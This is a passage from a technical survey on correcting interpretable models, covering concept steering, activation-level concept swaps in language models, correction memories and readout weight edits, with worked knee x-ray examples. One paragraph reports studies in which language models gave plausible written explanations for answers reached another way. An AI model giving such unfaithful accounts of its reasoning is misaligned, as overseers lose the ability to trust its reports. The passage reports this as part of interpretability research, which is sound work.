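where k_t is the estimate at position t. With estimates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at three positions, the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. A high estimate at any one position is enough to match the label. Guide Labs reports that Steerling detects known concepts in held-out text with an AUC of 96.2%, which is good. But no label ever checks the estimate at a particular word, and that is the value someone would edit to change that word.

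Leakage is possible here too. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept named "sports" that also carries information about gender. Someone could still use the model's arithmetic to correctly predict the effect of changing the concept's value, but the name would only partly describe what they had changed. To limit leakage, training follows a schedule for feeding forward the labelled concept values in place of the model's own estimates.

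### Steering a whole text

*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) describes two ways to steer Steerling. The first pushes a text towards a concept by injecting the concept's embedding only at positions that are still masked, so the injection fades as the block fills up. The second suppresses a concept by removing its contribution in the concept module.

In one demonstration, Nguyen gave the model the prompt "Things to know before you start" followed by the number 1. Without steering, the model continued with advice on installing software on a Mac. When Nguyen injected five different concepts in turn, the model continued the same prompt on five different subjects.

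A larger test covered 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. Another language model, Mistral-24B, scored every text for the presence of the concept and for quality.

| | Concept score | Quality score | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.015 | 1.633 | 0.029 |
| Steered | 0.783 | 1.371 | 0.997 |

Steering clearly brought in the requested concepts but reduced quality by 16%. The harmonic mean is poor evidence for Nguyen's view that steering doesn't seriously trade one score for the other. The unsteered concept score was almost zero, so nearly any method that mentioned the topic would have raised the mean.

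The unsteered model is also the only comparison in Nguyen's table, and nothing prompted it to write about the concept. A person who wants text about tenancy law can ask for it in a prompt. Nguyen argues that prompts are often unreliable and don't reveal which internal mechanism produced the result, which is a fair point, but the table doesn't compare steering with prompting.

Ordinary language models, which have no built-in concepts, can also be steered. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, searched three such models for small sets of neurons that switch on a task. They compared each neuron's activation on prompts with ten worked examples and on prompts with none, and estimated which differences would most raise the score of the right answer. They then adjusted together which neurons to change and by how much. On 12 tasks, such as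 translating English words into French, changing 1 to 64 neurons (fewer than 0.1% of those considered) was typically enough and often worked as well as the ten examples.

Their results also show why the joint adjustment matters. Some of the 16 neurons that the initial estimate ranked highest for translation lowered the score of the correct word when changed alone, and the best setting for one neuron depended on the setting of another. Someone editing an ordinary network therefore can't assume that the effects of two helpful edits will add up, as they do in Steerling's last layer, at least for the logits of the next step.

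Ernst and colleagues fit each intervention to a task and then use the same one on every prompt, so it works more like switching on a task than correcting a single output. An intervention can make a model translate, but it doesn't identify the word the model misread in a particular sentence.

### Does the model reason with its concepts?

A short forum post with the same title as the release announcement, *Steerling-8B*, argues that training units to match concept labels could make a model look interpretable even if those concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The post doesn't test this claim.

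The objection is too strong if taken literally. The named concepts' embeddings are used to calculate every word's logit, so changing a concept's value changes the logits unless its embedding is irrelevant to the words in question. Nguyen's steering results also suggest that many of the embeddings roughly represent the concepts they are named after.

A weaker version is harder to answer. Steerling's concept module comes after the whole main network, so the network has already combined the facts in the prompt before the module estimates any concepts. Editing those estimates can't make the network redo that computation with a changed fact. It can only change which words are likely at the current step, and those words then affect later steps.

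Suppose the module had concepts for both Einstein and Newton, and someone lowered "Einstein" and raised "Newton" for the question about Einstein's first name. This would make "Isaac" more likely only if the Newton embedding happened to favour that word, because the network wouldn't look up Newton's first name. Most people would call this a change of topic, and the concept in Nguyen's demonstration, "Tenant-landlord Legal Relations", is a topic.

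Madsen and colleagues say that their guarantee covers specified questions about how an output breaks down into parts, and that they don't claim people can understand the entire model. Editing Steerling's concepts is therefore a reasonable way to change what a text is about, but the edit is in the wrong place to change an inference.

### From a bad output to the training data

Madsen and colleagues also propose a loop for investigating Steerling's outputs, in which a person finds the concepts that contributed to a bad passage, retrieves similar passages from the training data, and then suppresses or amplifies a concept to correct the output without retraining the model.

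The retrieval step searches an index of about 11 billion passages, each compressed to 64 bytes. To check the search, the researchers looked up 1,000 passages taken from the index itself. The right passage was among the top ten results 96.8% of the time. This shows that the search can find a copy of the query, but not that the retrieved passages explain the output.

Madsen and colleagues explicitly claim similarity, not causation. To show that a passage influenced an output, they would have to estimate how the model would behave if it had been trained without the passage. The release announcement is less careful and promises to trace outputs to the training data that "drove" them.

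The paper's criterion for meaningful retrieval is that the similarity scores come from the encoder that feeds the model's predictions, but the index vectors come from the separate, smaller model that labelled the passages. Two passages could be close in the smaller model's representation and far apart in Steerling's, so a retrieved passage is best treated as a lead for a person to check before anyone changes the training data.

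### Replacing a fact on the way to an answer

The best evidence that editing a fact can change a model's answer accordingly comes from transformers, the standard design for language models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) examines Anthropic's Claude models, which have no labelled concept layer.

The Jacobian lens finds a direction in the activations for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the activations slightly along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average over a thousand prompts, to produce "spider" either next or later in the text. A probe, by contrast, detects only correlations.

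To replace one concept with another, the researchers measure how much of each direction is present and exchange the two amounts. If V is a matrix whose two columns are the directions, and V⁺ is its pseudoinverse, the steps are

c = V⁺h, h′ = h + V·(swap(c) − c).

If the activations contain 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", they contain 0.5 units of "spider" and 3 of "ant" after the exchange. Everything outside those two directions stays the same. The researchers make this exchange at every position in the prompt and then run the rest of the model's computation.

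In one case, the model was asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens detects it in the middle layers. After the exchange, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. In another case, the model was completing a rhyme and had chosen "fight" as the last word. Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the edit also changed the word before the rhyme.

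On 50 such prompts, with the replacement chosen at random from the same category, the answer changed to match the replacement in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The researchers tested whether the "ant" direction simply contains some "6". They swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each edit worked. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model still had to compute the answer from them.

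They also built a second representation of each intermediate concept by averaging activations over prompts that implied it in different ways. They split this representation into the part that the lens directions could reproduce and the remainder. The lens part accounted for about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the much larger remainder changed the answer in 28%, and in 6% when the researchers stopped the edit from spreading back into the lens part. A probe trained to find "spider" could therefore pick up mostly information that has little effect on the answer.

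#### Where the exchange fails

The same edit should work in any question about the concept. For example, replacing France with China should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The matching answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the edit. The edit worked best for countries and worst for numbers. Failures were concentrated in cases where the original concept was only weakly present along its lens direction.

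The edit also doesn't affect some computations. In one experiment, the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's internal state. When they asked what language the passage was in, the answer changed to French, and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It also still detected a French sentence inserted into the text.

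This is the residual path problem again, in a network without a designed bottleneck. The model stores the same fact in more than one place, and different tasks depend on different copies. Correcting one copy therefore doesn't guarantee that the rest of the answer will be consistent with the correction.

### When the model just repeats the edit

In September 2026, Wang and Reid extended this method to Mamba models in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*. A transformer attends to all the earlier tokens, while a Mamba model carries a running summary of them, called its recurrent state. An intermediate concept in a Mamba model can therefore be in the recurrent state, the activations at the current token, or both. Wang and Reid also tested Nemotron-3.5, which combines Mamba layers with transformer-style attention, and Pythia, a small transformer.

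They compared several ways of editing. Let x be the activations, and let a and b be unit-length directions for the old and new concepts. Signed transfer computes

x′ = x + (x·a)(b − a).

If x·a is 2, the formula subtracts 2 units of Einstein and adds 2 of Newton. But if x·a is −2, it pushes the activations away from Newton. Wang and Reid's alternative, sign-guarded steering, replaces x·a with its absolute value so that it always pushes the activations towards the new concept.

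Sign-guarded steering was very effective at making a chosen word a likely output. In a test where models named a member of a category, such as a country, it put the chosen answer among the five most likely next tokens in 333 of 335 trials on Mamba-2 and in all 621 trials on Nemotron. The exchange used by Gurnee and colleagues did so in 114 trials on Mamba-2 and 130 on Nemotron.

Editing worked poorly when the answer had to follow from the new concept. The table gives results for 90 two-step questions, with edits to both the state and the current activations in every model except Pythia, which has no recurrent state.

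| | Right before any edit | Requested answer after exchange | After signed transfer | After sign-guarded steering | Sign-guarded steering produced the edited concept itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 20 | 6 | 11 | 4 | 55 |
| Mamba-2 | 25 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 37 |
| Mamba-3 | 27 | 6 | 14 | 0 | 74 |
| Nemotron-3.5 | 49 | 15 | 31 | 1 | 73 |
| Pythia | 19 | 5 | 9 | 2 | 72 |

In the Einstein question, all four models with a recurrent state answered "Albert" before the edit. After sign-guarded steering towards Newton, all four answered "Newton" instead of "Isaac". After the exchange, by contrast, three of the four still answered "Albert".

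One plausible explanation is that pushing hard along the Newton direction makes the word "Newton" more likely than any answer the model works out from it, because the lens directions are defined by what makes a model say a word. Wang and Reid list this kind of competition among several hypotheses, along with disrupted reasoning and edits that build up from layer to layer, but their data can't distinguish between them.

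The result also depends on where the edit is made. On Mamba-3, sign-guarded steering of the recurrent state alone gave the requested answer in 16 of 90 trials. One of these already met the criterion before any edit, and random edits of the same size scored 1. Steering the current activations as well reduced the count to 0. In 11 of the 16 trials, the combined edit made the model output the new concept itself. For example, when the researchers replaced an elephant with a snake, editing the state alone produced the requested answer, "tongue", but the combined edit produced "snake". An earlier version of signed transfer, also applied to the state alone, did slightly better, with 19.

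Intermediate concepts in Mamba-2 were easier to read than to edit. In all six kinds of task, lenses on the model's recurrent state recovered unspoken intermediate concepts better than lenses on its current activations. But sign-guarded steering of that state gave the requested answer in only 2 of 90 trials, and one of those two needed no edit.

#### Comparing the two studies

Edits succeeded in 70% of trials on Claude and in 16 of 90 on Mamba-3. This comparison of architectures is unfair to Mamba, because the Mamba models have at most 2.8 billion parameters and answered fewer than a third of the questions correctly before anyone edited them. If a model can't work out Einstein's first name, it probably can't work out Newton's after an edit.

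The results are different for questions that the models originally got right. On these, signed transfer produced the requested answer in 29 of 49 trials on Nemotron (59%), similar to the result for Claude Haiku. It did so in 11 of 27 trials on Mamba-3 and 6 of 19 on Pythia, the transformer, but never worked on Mamba-2. Model ability and the choice of edit therefore probably explain much of the difference, although the studies used different prompts, and a model that got the original question right may lack the knowledge needed for the replacement answer.

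Both studies start with the concept that the prompt calls for, replace it with another, and count a success when the answer becomes wrong in the expected way. This is a good test of control, but it doesn't test correction in the sense that matters to a radiologist. To correct a mistake, someone would have to discover that the model had picked Newton when the prompt described Einstein, and then put Einstein back. That may be harder than the published rates suggest, because Gurnee and colleagues found that exchanges often fail when the original concept is weakly present, and a model that gets the answer wrong may not represent any single concept strongly.

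### Intermediates written in words

A person doesn't need to search through activations if the intermediate step is ordinary text. *Caption Bottleneck Models* does this for images. A frozen image-and-language model writes several captions for each photograph, and a program removes the names of classes and groups from them. A separate text classifier then scores each caption and averages the scores. The classifier never receives the photograph, so it can't use anything the captions leave out. It was also trained separately from the caption writer, so the caption writer couldn't learn to signal the right answer through wording that only the classifier could interpret.

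In the edits described earlier, the researchers added the top-ranked phrase for the true class. They had ranked phrases by how much the classifier's score for that class fell when they deleted each one from a caption. This made the edits even more likely to succeed, because each "correction" was the phrase that the classifier was already known to rely on most for that class, whether or not it described the photograph.

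Even with this help, accuracy on the bird photographs rose only from 41.7% to 55.5%. One reason may be that the edit added a phrase without removing anything. If the caption already included "brown wing", adding "bright red wing" left the classifier with both descriptions. A person correcting a caption would presumably also delete the mistake, and the experiment doesn't measure how well that works.

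#### Editing a chain of thought

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person can rewrite one line and have the model continue from there. This resembles an intervention on a concept, except that the model still receives the original question and can use it to produce an answer that doesn't depend on the edited line.

Suppose a model is asked for the dose of a drug given at 5 mg per kilogram to a patient who weighs 60 kg. The model writes that the patient weighs 80 kg and arrives at 400 mg. A nurse changes 80 to 60, and the model now gives 300 mg. The answer is right, but the nurse can't tell whether the model used her correction or reread the question and would have found the mistake without her. To check, she could have the model redo the calculation several times without her correction and see how often it still gives 400 mg.

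The reverse edit is a better test of how much the written reasoning controls the dose. If the model correctly wrote 60 and someone changes it to 80, an answer of 400 mg shows that the model relied on the edited line. An answer of 300 mg shows that it recovered the weight from the question or kept its earlier result. The second answer is safer for the patient, even though the written reasoning had less control over it. A high rate of following edits is therefore not good in itself, because the same model would also follow a nurse's typing error.

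There is reason to expect that models sometimes depart from their written steps. Madsen and colleagues point out that ordinary training does nothing to tie the written reasoning to the computation that produces the answer, and they cite studies from 2023 to 2025 in which a model gave a plausible explanation for an answer it had reached in another way. Gurnee and colleagues show that a capable model can also do without written steps. In their test, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any working. The lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers, and further experiments confirmed that the model used these values in that order. If someone edited a written "21" in a problem this easy, the model could still compute the original value internally and give the original answer.

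## Does a correction carry over to the next case?

An intervention changes an activation, which is a number the model computes for one input and then discards. It doesn't change the weights that turn x-rays into concept values and concept values into grades. Setting spur to 0 for the knee patient with the artefact lowered her probability of severe arthritis from 0.525 to 0.154. But if the next patient's x-ray has the same artefact and the same narrowing, the encoder will return 0.9 for spur again and the model will again give a probability of 0.525. Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) note in *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* that an expert can replace a wrong concept value, but the flaw in the encoder remains and similar errors may recur.

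### One corrected grade fits several rules

Suppose a developer wants a lasting fix and sets the readout's weight on spur to 0. The first patient's probability is now 0.154, the same as after the radiologist's edit. But for a patient with a real spur (spur 1, narrowing 0.2), the probability drops from 0.574 to 0.154, and the model misses her.

Retraining the encoder to return 0.1 on the artefact works better. The first patient gets 0.182, and the patient with the real spur stays at 0.574. Retraining could also fail less obviously, if the encoder learns to return 0.1 only for that one x-ray.

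| Change | First patient, at the time | First patient, rerun later | New patient, same artefact | Patient with a real spur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.574 |
| Spur value set to 0 once | 0.154 | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.574 |
| Readout weight on spur set to 0 | 0.154 | 0.154 | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Encoder repaired for the artefact | 0.182 | 0.182 | 0.182 | 0.574 |
| Encoder repaired for one x-ray only | 0.182 | 0.182 | 0.525 | 0.574 |

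With a cut-off of one half, all four changes give the first patient the same decision, so her corrected grade can't show which rule the model now follows. The other columns can, and they amount to a test that anyone can run:

1. Remove the edit and rerun the original x-ray. If the old answer returns, the edit changed only an activation.
2. Run x-rays from other patients with the same kind of artefact, leaving out any that the developer used to make the repair.
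3. Run x-rays whose grades should stay the same, such as those with real spurs.

The hardest test for step 3 is an x-ray that shows both the artefact and a real spur. An encoder that has learned to treat the artefact as evidence that there is no spur would pass everything in the table but fail on this x-ray.

Step 3 needs more than a few examples. If a repair damages 10% of real-spur cases, a random sample of 30 has about a 4% chance of containing none of the damaged cases (0.9³⁰), so even 30 clean results don't rule out a fairly high rate of damage. It also helps to compare probabilities, not just decisions, because a repair can push many patients close to the cut-off without moving any across it.

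### Encoder errors and readout errors

The developer who set the spur weight to 0 repaired the wrong part of the model. *Toward a Unified Framework for Debugging Concept-based Models* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2021) proposes a procedure to avoid this mistake. A person first checks whether some subset of the model's concepts is good enough to reach the right decision for the case. If so, the person corrects how the model combines the concepts; otherwise, they correct the concepts themselves. The paper argues that earlier methods usually dealt with one kind of fault and assumed the other was absent.

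In a concept bottleneck model, the radiologist can use a one-off intervention as the diagnostic tool by setting every concept to its true value and looking at the new decision.

| Result with all concepts correct | Likely fault | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The decision becomes right | Encoder | The encoder's weights, or a stored correction for similar inputs |
| The decision stays wrong, although the concepts determine it | Readout | The weights on the concepts |
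| The decision stays wrong, and patients with identical concept values have different correct grades | Incomplete concept set | The list of concepts |

Suppose a patient with severe arthritis has a narrowed joint and no spur, and the encoder predicts both correctly. The model gives her a 0.378 probability of severe arthritis and classifies her case as not severe, but she has no incorrect concept value to fix. If most patients with the same two values have severe arthritis, the readout's weight on narrowing is too low. But if another patient has the same values and a mild case, no readout can grade both patients correctly, because it receives the same inputs for each. The model needs another concept, perhaps cysts, which Koh and colleagues had to leave out.

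The radiologist could still get this patient the right grade by entering a spur that isn't there, which raises the probability to 0.818. But that would be a bad correction to store and reuse for other patients.

The diagnosis is less reliable in a model with leakage. True concept values can make such a model's decision worse, so an encoder error may look like a readout error. Repairing the encoder also changes the estimates the readout receives, so Lin and colleagues update the readout afterwards.

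A correction may need to apply to only one class or to all of them. Bontempelli and colleagues point out that snow is irrelevant to recognising a wolf but useful for recognising winter, while a scanning artefact in an x-ray should never count towards any class. In the knee model, though, the artefact has no concept of its own and is mixed into the estimate for spur, so a developer can't forbid the artefact by forbidding a concept.

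Even a durable correction may not survive further training. Bontempelli and colleagues describe an invented task in which half the positive images contain a green circle and half a pink triangle, but every positive training image also contains a yellow square. The model learns its own concepts, two for each class, and can classify the training images perfectly using the square alone. If a person forbids the model to use concept 1 because it detects the square, further training can make concept 2 detect the square instead. Bontempelli and colleagues propose penalizing any concept that resembles a forbidden one, but their paper reports no experiments. A developer should therefore repeat the three-step test after each round of training.

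### Storing corrections in a memory

The concept bottleneck memory model, from *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, leaves the encoder and readout unchanged and adds two linked memories. The mistake memory holds the encodings (the activations that enter the encoder's last layer) of inputs the model got wrong. The intervention memory holds the concept values a person supplied for each of those inputs.

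For a new input, the model works as follows.

1. Compute the input's encoding.
2. Find the nearest encoding in the mistake memory by Euclidean distance.
3. If the distance is below a threshold, t, overwrite the concepts with the stored values for that mistake. Otherwise keep the encoder's estimates.
4. Run the readout.

The memory is meant only for encoder errors. When developers fill it from known mistakes, they include a case only if the decision was wrong and the concept estimates fell below a set accuracy. This keeps out cases where the encoder was right and the readout failed.

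A stored correction also has to cover the right concepts. If the radiologist's entry for the artefact covers only spur, the model's estimate of narrowing for the next patient stays unchanged. An entry that covered all the concepts would also replace that estimate with the first patient's value.

#### Choosing the threshold

A small t means that the model hardly ever reuses a correction, and a large t means that it reuses corrections on patients they don't fit. The paper's solution is to choose the largest t for which the corrections remain valid. A correction is valid for an input if

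f(g(x)) = y implies f(c̃) = y,

where c̃ is the concept vector after the correction. In words, a decision that was right must stay right. The full condition is that whenever two encodings lie within t of each other, any correction that is valid for one input is valid for the other.

A stored case's own correction meets this condition automatically, because the case began as a wrong decision, and a wrong decision counts as valid even if it stays wrong. The condition does protect nearby cases that the model already gets right.

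The researchers also express the condition for a whole dataset, requiring accuracy with the memory to be at least as high as without it. They describe this as the same idea in other words, but it is easier to satisfy. In an invented example, the memory holds the first patient's correction. Three other x-rays with the artefact lie at distances 1, 2 and 4 from hers, and an x-ray with a real spur lies at distance 3.

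| Threshold | Artefact cases repaired | Real spurs missed | Meets the case-by-case condition | Meets the dataset condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 4.5 | 3 | 1 | No | Yes |

Both thresholds give the model two more correct decisions than before. But the largest threshold that meets the dataset condition is 4.5. Choosing it sets a real spur to 0 and gives that patient 0.154, so the stored correction has the same effect on her as removing the spur weight.

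### How well the memory worked

The researchers tested the model on three tasks, using a program to supply corrections from the dataset's labels. The first task used photographs of birds with added blur, noise, colour changes or blacked-out areas. In the other two, the encoder identified a handwritten digit and the readout decided whether it was odd or even. The unbalanced version left out 95% of the training images of the digit 9, and in the coloured version, colour was a misleading clue to the digit.

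They compared the memory with fine-tuning the model on the data the corrections came from. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions, with the standard deviation across the distorted versions for the bird photographs and across five runs for the digits.

| | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Memory model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted birds | 64.8 ± 2.7 | 74.7 ± 1.8 | 69.1 ± 5.5 |
| Unbalanced digits | 91.2 ± 0.1 | 91.8 ± 0.4 | 94.0 ± 1.2 |
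| Coloured digits | 68.6 ± 0.3 | 88.1 ± 0.8 | 74.9 ± 2.1 |

The memory improved on the base model in all three tasks, but fine-tuning did better in two of them. The paper describes the two methods as on par except on the coloured digits. That description is generous for the bird task, where fine-tuning was 5.6 points ahead on average, although the memory's results varied a lot between kinds of distortion.

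After a single pass through the data, the fine-tuned model scored 67.4% on the birds and 70.6% on the coloured digits, both lower than the memory's scores. With longer training, it reached the figures in the table.

The memory did much better on the cases where it reused a correction.

| | Cases with a reused correction | Base accuracy on them | Accuracy with the memory | Share of all the model's mistakes left without a correction |
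|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted birds | 289 ± 216 | 5.0 ± 1.7 | 88.7 ± 5.4 | 87% |
| Unbalanced digits | 416 ± 207 | 22.5 ± 5.7 | 93.7 ± 1.9 | 64% |
| Coloured digits | 913 ± 343 | 20.1 ± 7.1 | 85.9 ± 4.7 | 73% |

The memory did well on the few cases it selected. It reused a correction for only about 5% of the bird test photographs. The researchers preferred this because they wanted reused corrections to be reliable, even if the model missed many chances to apply them. The memory also applied a stored correction to between 0.8% and 3.2% of the decisions that were already right. The paper doesn't report how many of those became wrong.

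Fine-tuning suits the coloured digits because an encoder that relies on colour can misread any image. Further training can stop the encoder from relying on colour, while a memory corrects only images close to a stored mistake.

They also show why it is worth checking the concepts as well as the decision. On the selected images, 95.5% of the concept values were right. Each image has ten values, one for each digit, and a wrongly copied digit makes two of them wrong, which implies that about 22% of the selected images received the wrong digit. Only 14% ended up with the wrong answer to "odd or even", because the other wrong digits happened to have the right parity, as when a 9 receives the correction for a 7.

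#### Was it really the next case?

The bird result is weak evidence that corrections carry over, because the researchers filled the memory with corrections for the original test photographs and then tested it on distorted copies of them. That is closer to rerunning the first patient's x-ray with added noise than to examining a new patient. Copying all the concept values is also safe in this test, because the original and the copy show the same bird.

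The model sometimes failed to recognise even a copy of a corrected photograph. Two kinds of speckled noise changed the encodings so much that it found far fewer matches, and the researchers think this contributed to the large variation in the results. The memory's benefit on birds grew roughly in proportion to the number of stored corrections, as one would expect if each correction mostly helped with copies of its own photograph.

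The digit tests are better evidence because the corrections came from different images than the ones used for testing. A quarter of the stored mistakes was enough to improve accuracy. When the researchers repeated the unbalanced test with each of the other nine digits, average accuracy rose from 92.9% to 95.0%.

The memory helps only when mistakes resemble each other. On ordinary handwritten digits, the base model was right 97.7% of the time and its few errors were isolated. The model never reused a correction, and accuracy stayed the same. A model trained on handwritten digits and tested on photographs of house numbers made systematic mistakes throughout. It reused corrections about 7,800 times, but accuracy rose only from 51.0% to 57.3% on a task where guessing gives about 50%.

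#### Asking a person instead

The mistake memory can also flag an input for a person to check, without applying any correction. It flags an input when a chosen number of stored mistakes lie within the threshold. On the coloured digits, this picked out wrong decisions with an AUROC of 0.834, compared with 0.657 for the usual method of flagging low-confidence decisions. On the ordinary digits, the usual method did better, with 0.933 compared with 0.646 for the memory. Confidence is a poor guide to mistakes when the model has learned a misleading clue, because the model then makes wrong decisions with high confidence.

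For the knee model, flagging x-rays that resemble the first patient's seems safer than reusing the correction automatically. A radiologist can then check whether the spur is real, though this takes time that automatic reuse was supposed to save.

A memory has practical advantages over fine-tuning. Adding a correction requires no training, and people can inspect the entries and delete wrong ones. Removing the effect of one wrong example from fine-tuned weights is much harder. But the researchers assumed in their tests that every correction was right. Unlike a careless edit to one activation, which affects one patient, a careless memory entry can harm every later patient whose x-ray looks similar. The researchers also warn that someone could add wrong entries on purpose.

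### Later work

The memory model dates from 2023 and has few direct successors. Of the many ways to improve interventions that Knab and colleagues discuss in their 2026 survey, only the memory model reapplies a person's correction to other inputs. Three of the four researchers who developed the memory model also worked on the survey, so they would probably know of a close successor. The survey lists the balance between automation and user control as an open question. Some newer methods correct the model itself, including the one by Lin and colleagues and *Intervening in Black Box* (2025), which modifies an ordinary network to correct errors beyond a single input.

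He et al. (2025), in *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification*, adjust concept values without retraining. On medical images from outside the training domain, some useful concepts respond too weakly and some confusing ones respond when they shouldn't. A mask amplifies the weak ones and suppresses the confusing ones. If the same mask applies to every image from a new hospital, it works like a change to the model's rule for that hospital. In a linear readout, multiplying the spur value by 0 has the same effect as setting the spur weight to 0, so a mask that suppressed spurs would correct the errors caused by the artefact but miss real spurs at that hospital.

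Correction memory has developed further in neighbouring fields. In image segmentation, where a model outlines the objects in a picture, *Explainable Human-in-the-Loop Segmentation via Critic Feedback Signals* (2025) describes a system that stores the colours and textures of each region a person corrects, then automatically applies the correction to similar-looking regions in other images.

*CorrMem* (2026) also stores corrections for segmentation, but compares them with a new image piece by piece. It divides the image into 1,024 patches and scores each stored example by its best match:

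a_j = max over i of S_ij,

where S_ij is the similarity between patch i and stored example j. It then retrieves up to three pieces of guidance whose scores exceed a threshold. Matching patches could suit the knee artefact, which might occupy one corner of the x-ray and barely affect an encoding of the whole image. But a strong match in one patch only shows that something like the artefact is present. It doesn't show that there is no real spur elsewhere on the knee.

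Similarity alone isn't enough to tell whether a correction applies to a new case. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) gives language agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps, a memory of corrections with explicit conditions for using them. Some of its test tasks closely resemble an earlier task but differ in the one respect that made the correction right. On these tasks, harmful use of the memory fell from 27.6% to 11.8%. It rose to 34.2% in an experiment on what the explicit conditions contribute.

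In the original environment, *COUNTERMEM* completed more tasks than a competing memory called ReasoningBank, although it found guidance for fewer of them (76.9% against 82.4%). Its success score dropped from 67.4 there to 52.6 in a new environment. These numbers come from agents working through tasks, not classifiers with a concept layer, so they don't transfer to knee x-rays, but the use of look-alikes does. An x-ray with a real spur where the artefact usually appears is a look-alike, and the published tests of the concept bottleneck memory model include no such case.

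## How can the rule itself be changed?

A memory of corrections works around a faulty rule without changing the model's weights, but a developer who wants to change the rule itself has to change them. In a concept bottleneck model, the developer can change the weights of the readout, whose individual effects a person can usually see, or the weights of the encoder, which nobody can interpret individually. A network without named concepts doesn't offer this choice, so developers first have to find something in its activations to target.

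### Deleting a weight in the readout

The simplest edit sets one readout weight to zero. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) tested this in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* on post hoc bottlenecks, which add a probe and a new readout to an already trained network.

1. For each concept, run 50 images that show it and 50 that don't through the network, and fit a flat boundary between the two sets of activations. The vector at right angles to the boundary, v, is the concept's direction.
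2. Score each training image on concept i by projecting its activations, z, onto that direction: ĉᵢ = (z·vᵢ)/‖vᵢ‖².
3. Train a linear readout on the scores, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero.

The penalty is proportional to α·Σ|w| + (1 − α)·Σw². With α = 0.99, it consists almost entirely of the first term, which makes some weights exactly zero. A person then has only a short list of nonzero weights to look through.

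The concept images can come from a different dataset than the training images. If no concept images are available, CLIP can turn a written description of the concept into a direction, although Yuksekgonul and colleagues found this less reliable for specialised concepts such as "blue-whitish veil", a sign of melanoma.

The loss in accuracy depends on the concepts. With eight dermatology concepts, the bottleneck had an AUROC of 0.947 at detecting malignant skin lesions, compared with 0.963 for the original network. With 170 general concepts and 100 classes of everyday photographs, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0%. A hybrid version regains most of the lost accuracy by adding a residual path, which is a second linear readout of the raw activations. The developer trains this readout last, with the concept weights frozen.

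To test edits, the researchers built ten tasks in which one class looks different after training. In one of them, every training picture of a table also contains a dog, while the test pictures show tables with cats. They deleted the table class's weight on "dog". In a second version of the edit, they also scaled up the class's remaining positive weights to restore the original total:

new wᵢ = wᵢ·(1 + deleted weight/remaining weight).

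| | Unedited | Weight deleted | Deleted and rescaled | Fine-tuned on the new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts only | 65.6% | 68.6% | 75.0% | 85.9% |
| With a residual path | 65.7% | 67.2% | 71.3% | 86.1% |

Most of the improvement came from rescaling. Suppose the table class has weights of 1.0 on dog, 0.6 on wood and 0.4 on legs. A picture of a wooden table without a dog scores 1 for wood, 1 for legs and 0 for dog, so its total for "table" is 1.0. Deleting the dog weight leaves that total unchanged because there is no dog in the picture. Rescaling doubles the other two weights and raises the total to 2.0, which makes the model less likely to miss the table. Deletion alone mostly helps with the opposite mistake, when the model takes something else for a table because there is a dog next to it. Deletion alone lowered accuracy in three of the ten tasks. With rescaling, accuracy rose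 in eight tasks and stayed the same in two.

Fine-tuning gained about twice as much as the better edit, but it requires labelled pictures from the new setting, while the edit requires only the name of the misleading concept. With a residual path, which bypasses the named concepts, the better edit gained about 6 points instead of 9, probably because information about the dog still reached the decision through that path.

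#### Letting people choose what to delete

In practice, developers have to identify the misleading concept themselves. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore asked 30 volunteers who were machine-learning practitioners or researchers to edit models for nine such tasks. For each task, a volunteer saw the affected class and the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for that class, and ticked the ones to delete. On average, they deleted 3.65 concepts per task in about 34 seconds.

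The volunteers' edits raised average accuracy on the affected class from 62.0% to 71.9%. Deleting the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60.4%, so the choice of concepts mattered. A program that could check each deletion against the test pictures reached 74.0%, not much better than the volunteers. Fine-tuning reached 82.4% on average, although the volunteers beat it in three of the nine tasks. All 30 volunteers improved their models on average, but only eight improved them in every task.

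The interface showed the volunteers which class had a problem, and the instructions suggested removing concepts that seemed unrelated to that class. Someone maintaining a deployed model would first have to notice that it had a problem with a particular class, such as keyboards.

Here the residual path barely changed the gain, which was 9.4 points with it and 9.9 without it. The first experiment used a different network and different concepts, so it is hard to say why the results disagree. Measuring an edit's effect on the whole hybrid model, not just on its concept part, is a sensible precaution.

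In the keyboard task, where every training picture of a keyboard also contained a cat, the volunteers raised the hybrid model's accuracy on keyboards from 52.0% to 78.8% and its accuracy over all five classes from 76.4% to 81.1%. Accuracy on the other four classes fell only slightly, by just under one point on average if the classes are equally large.

Deleting a concept's weight works well in these tasks because a dog is never evidence of a table. A bone spur, however, is real evidence of arthritis, so deleting its weight made the knee model miss a patient who had one.

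### Moving weight between two classes

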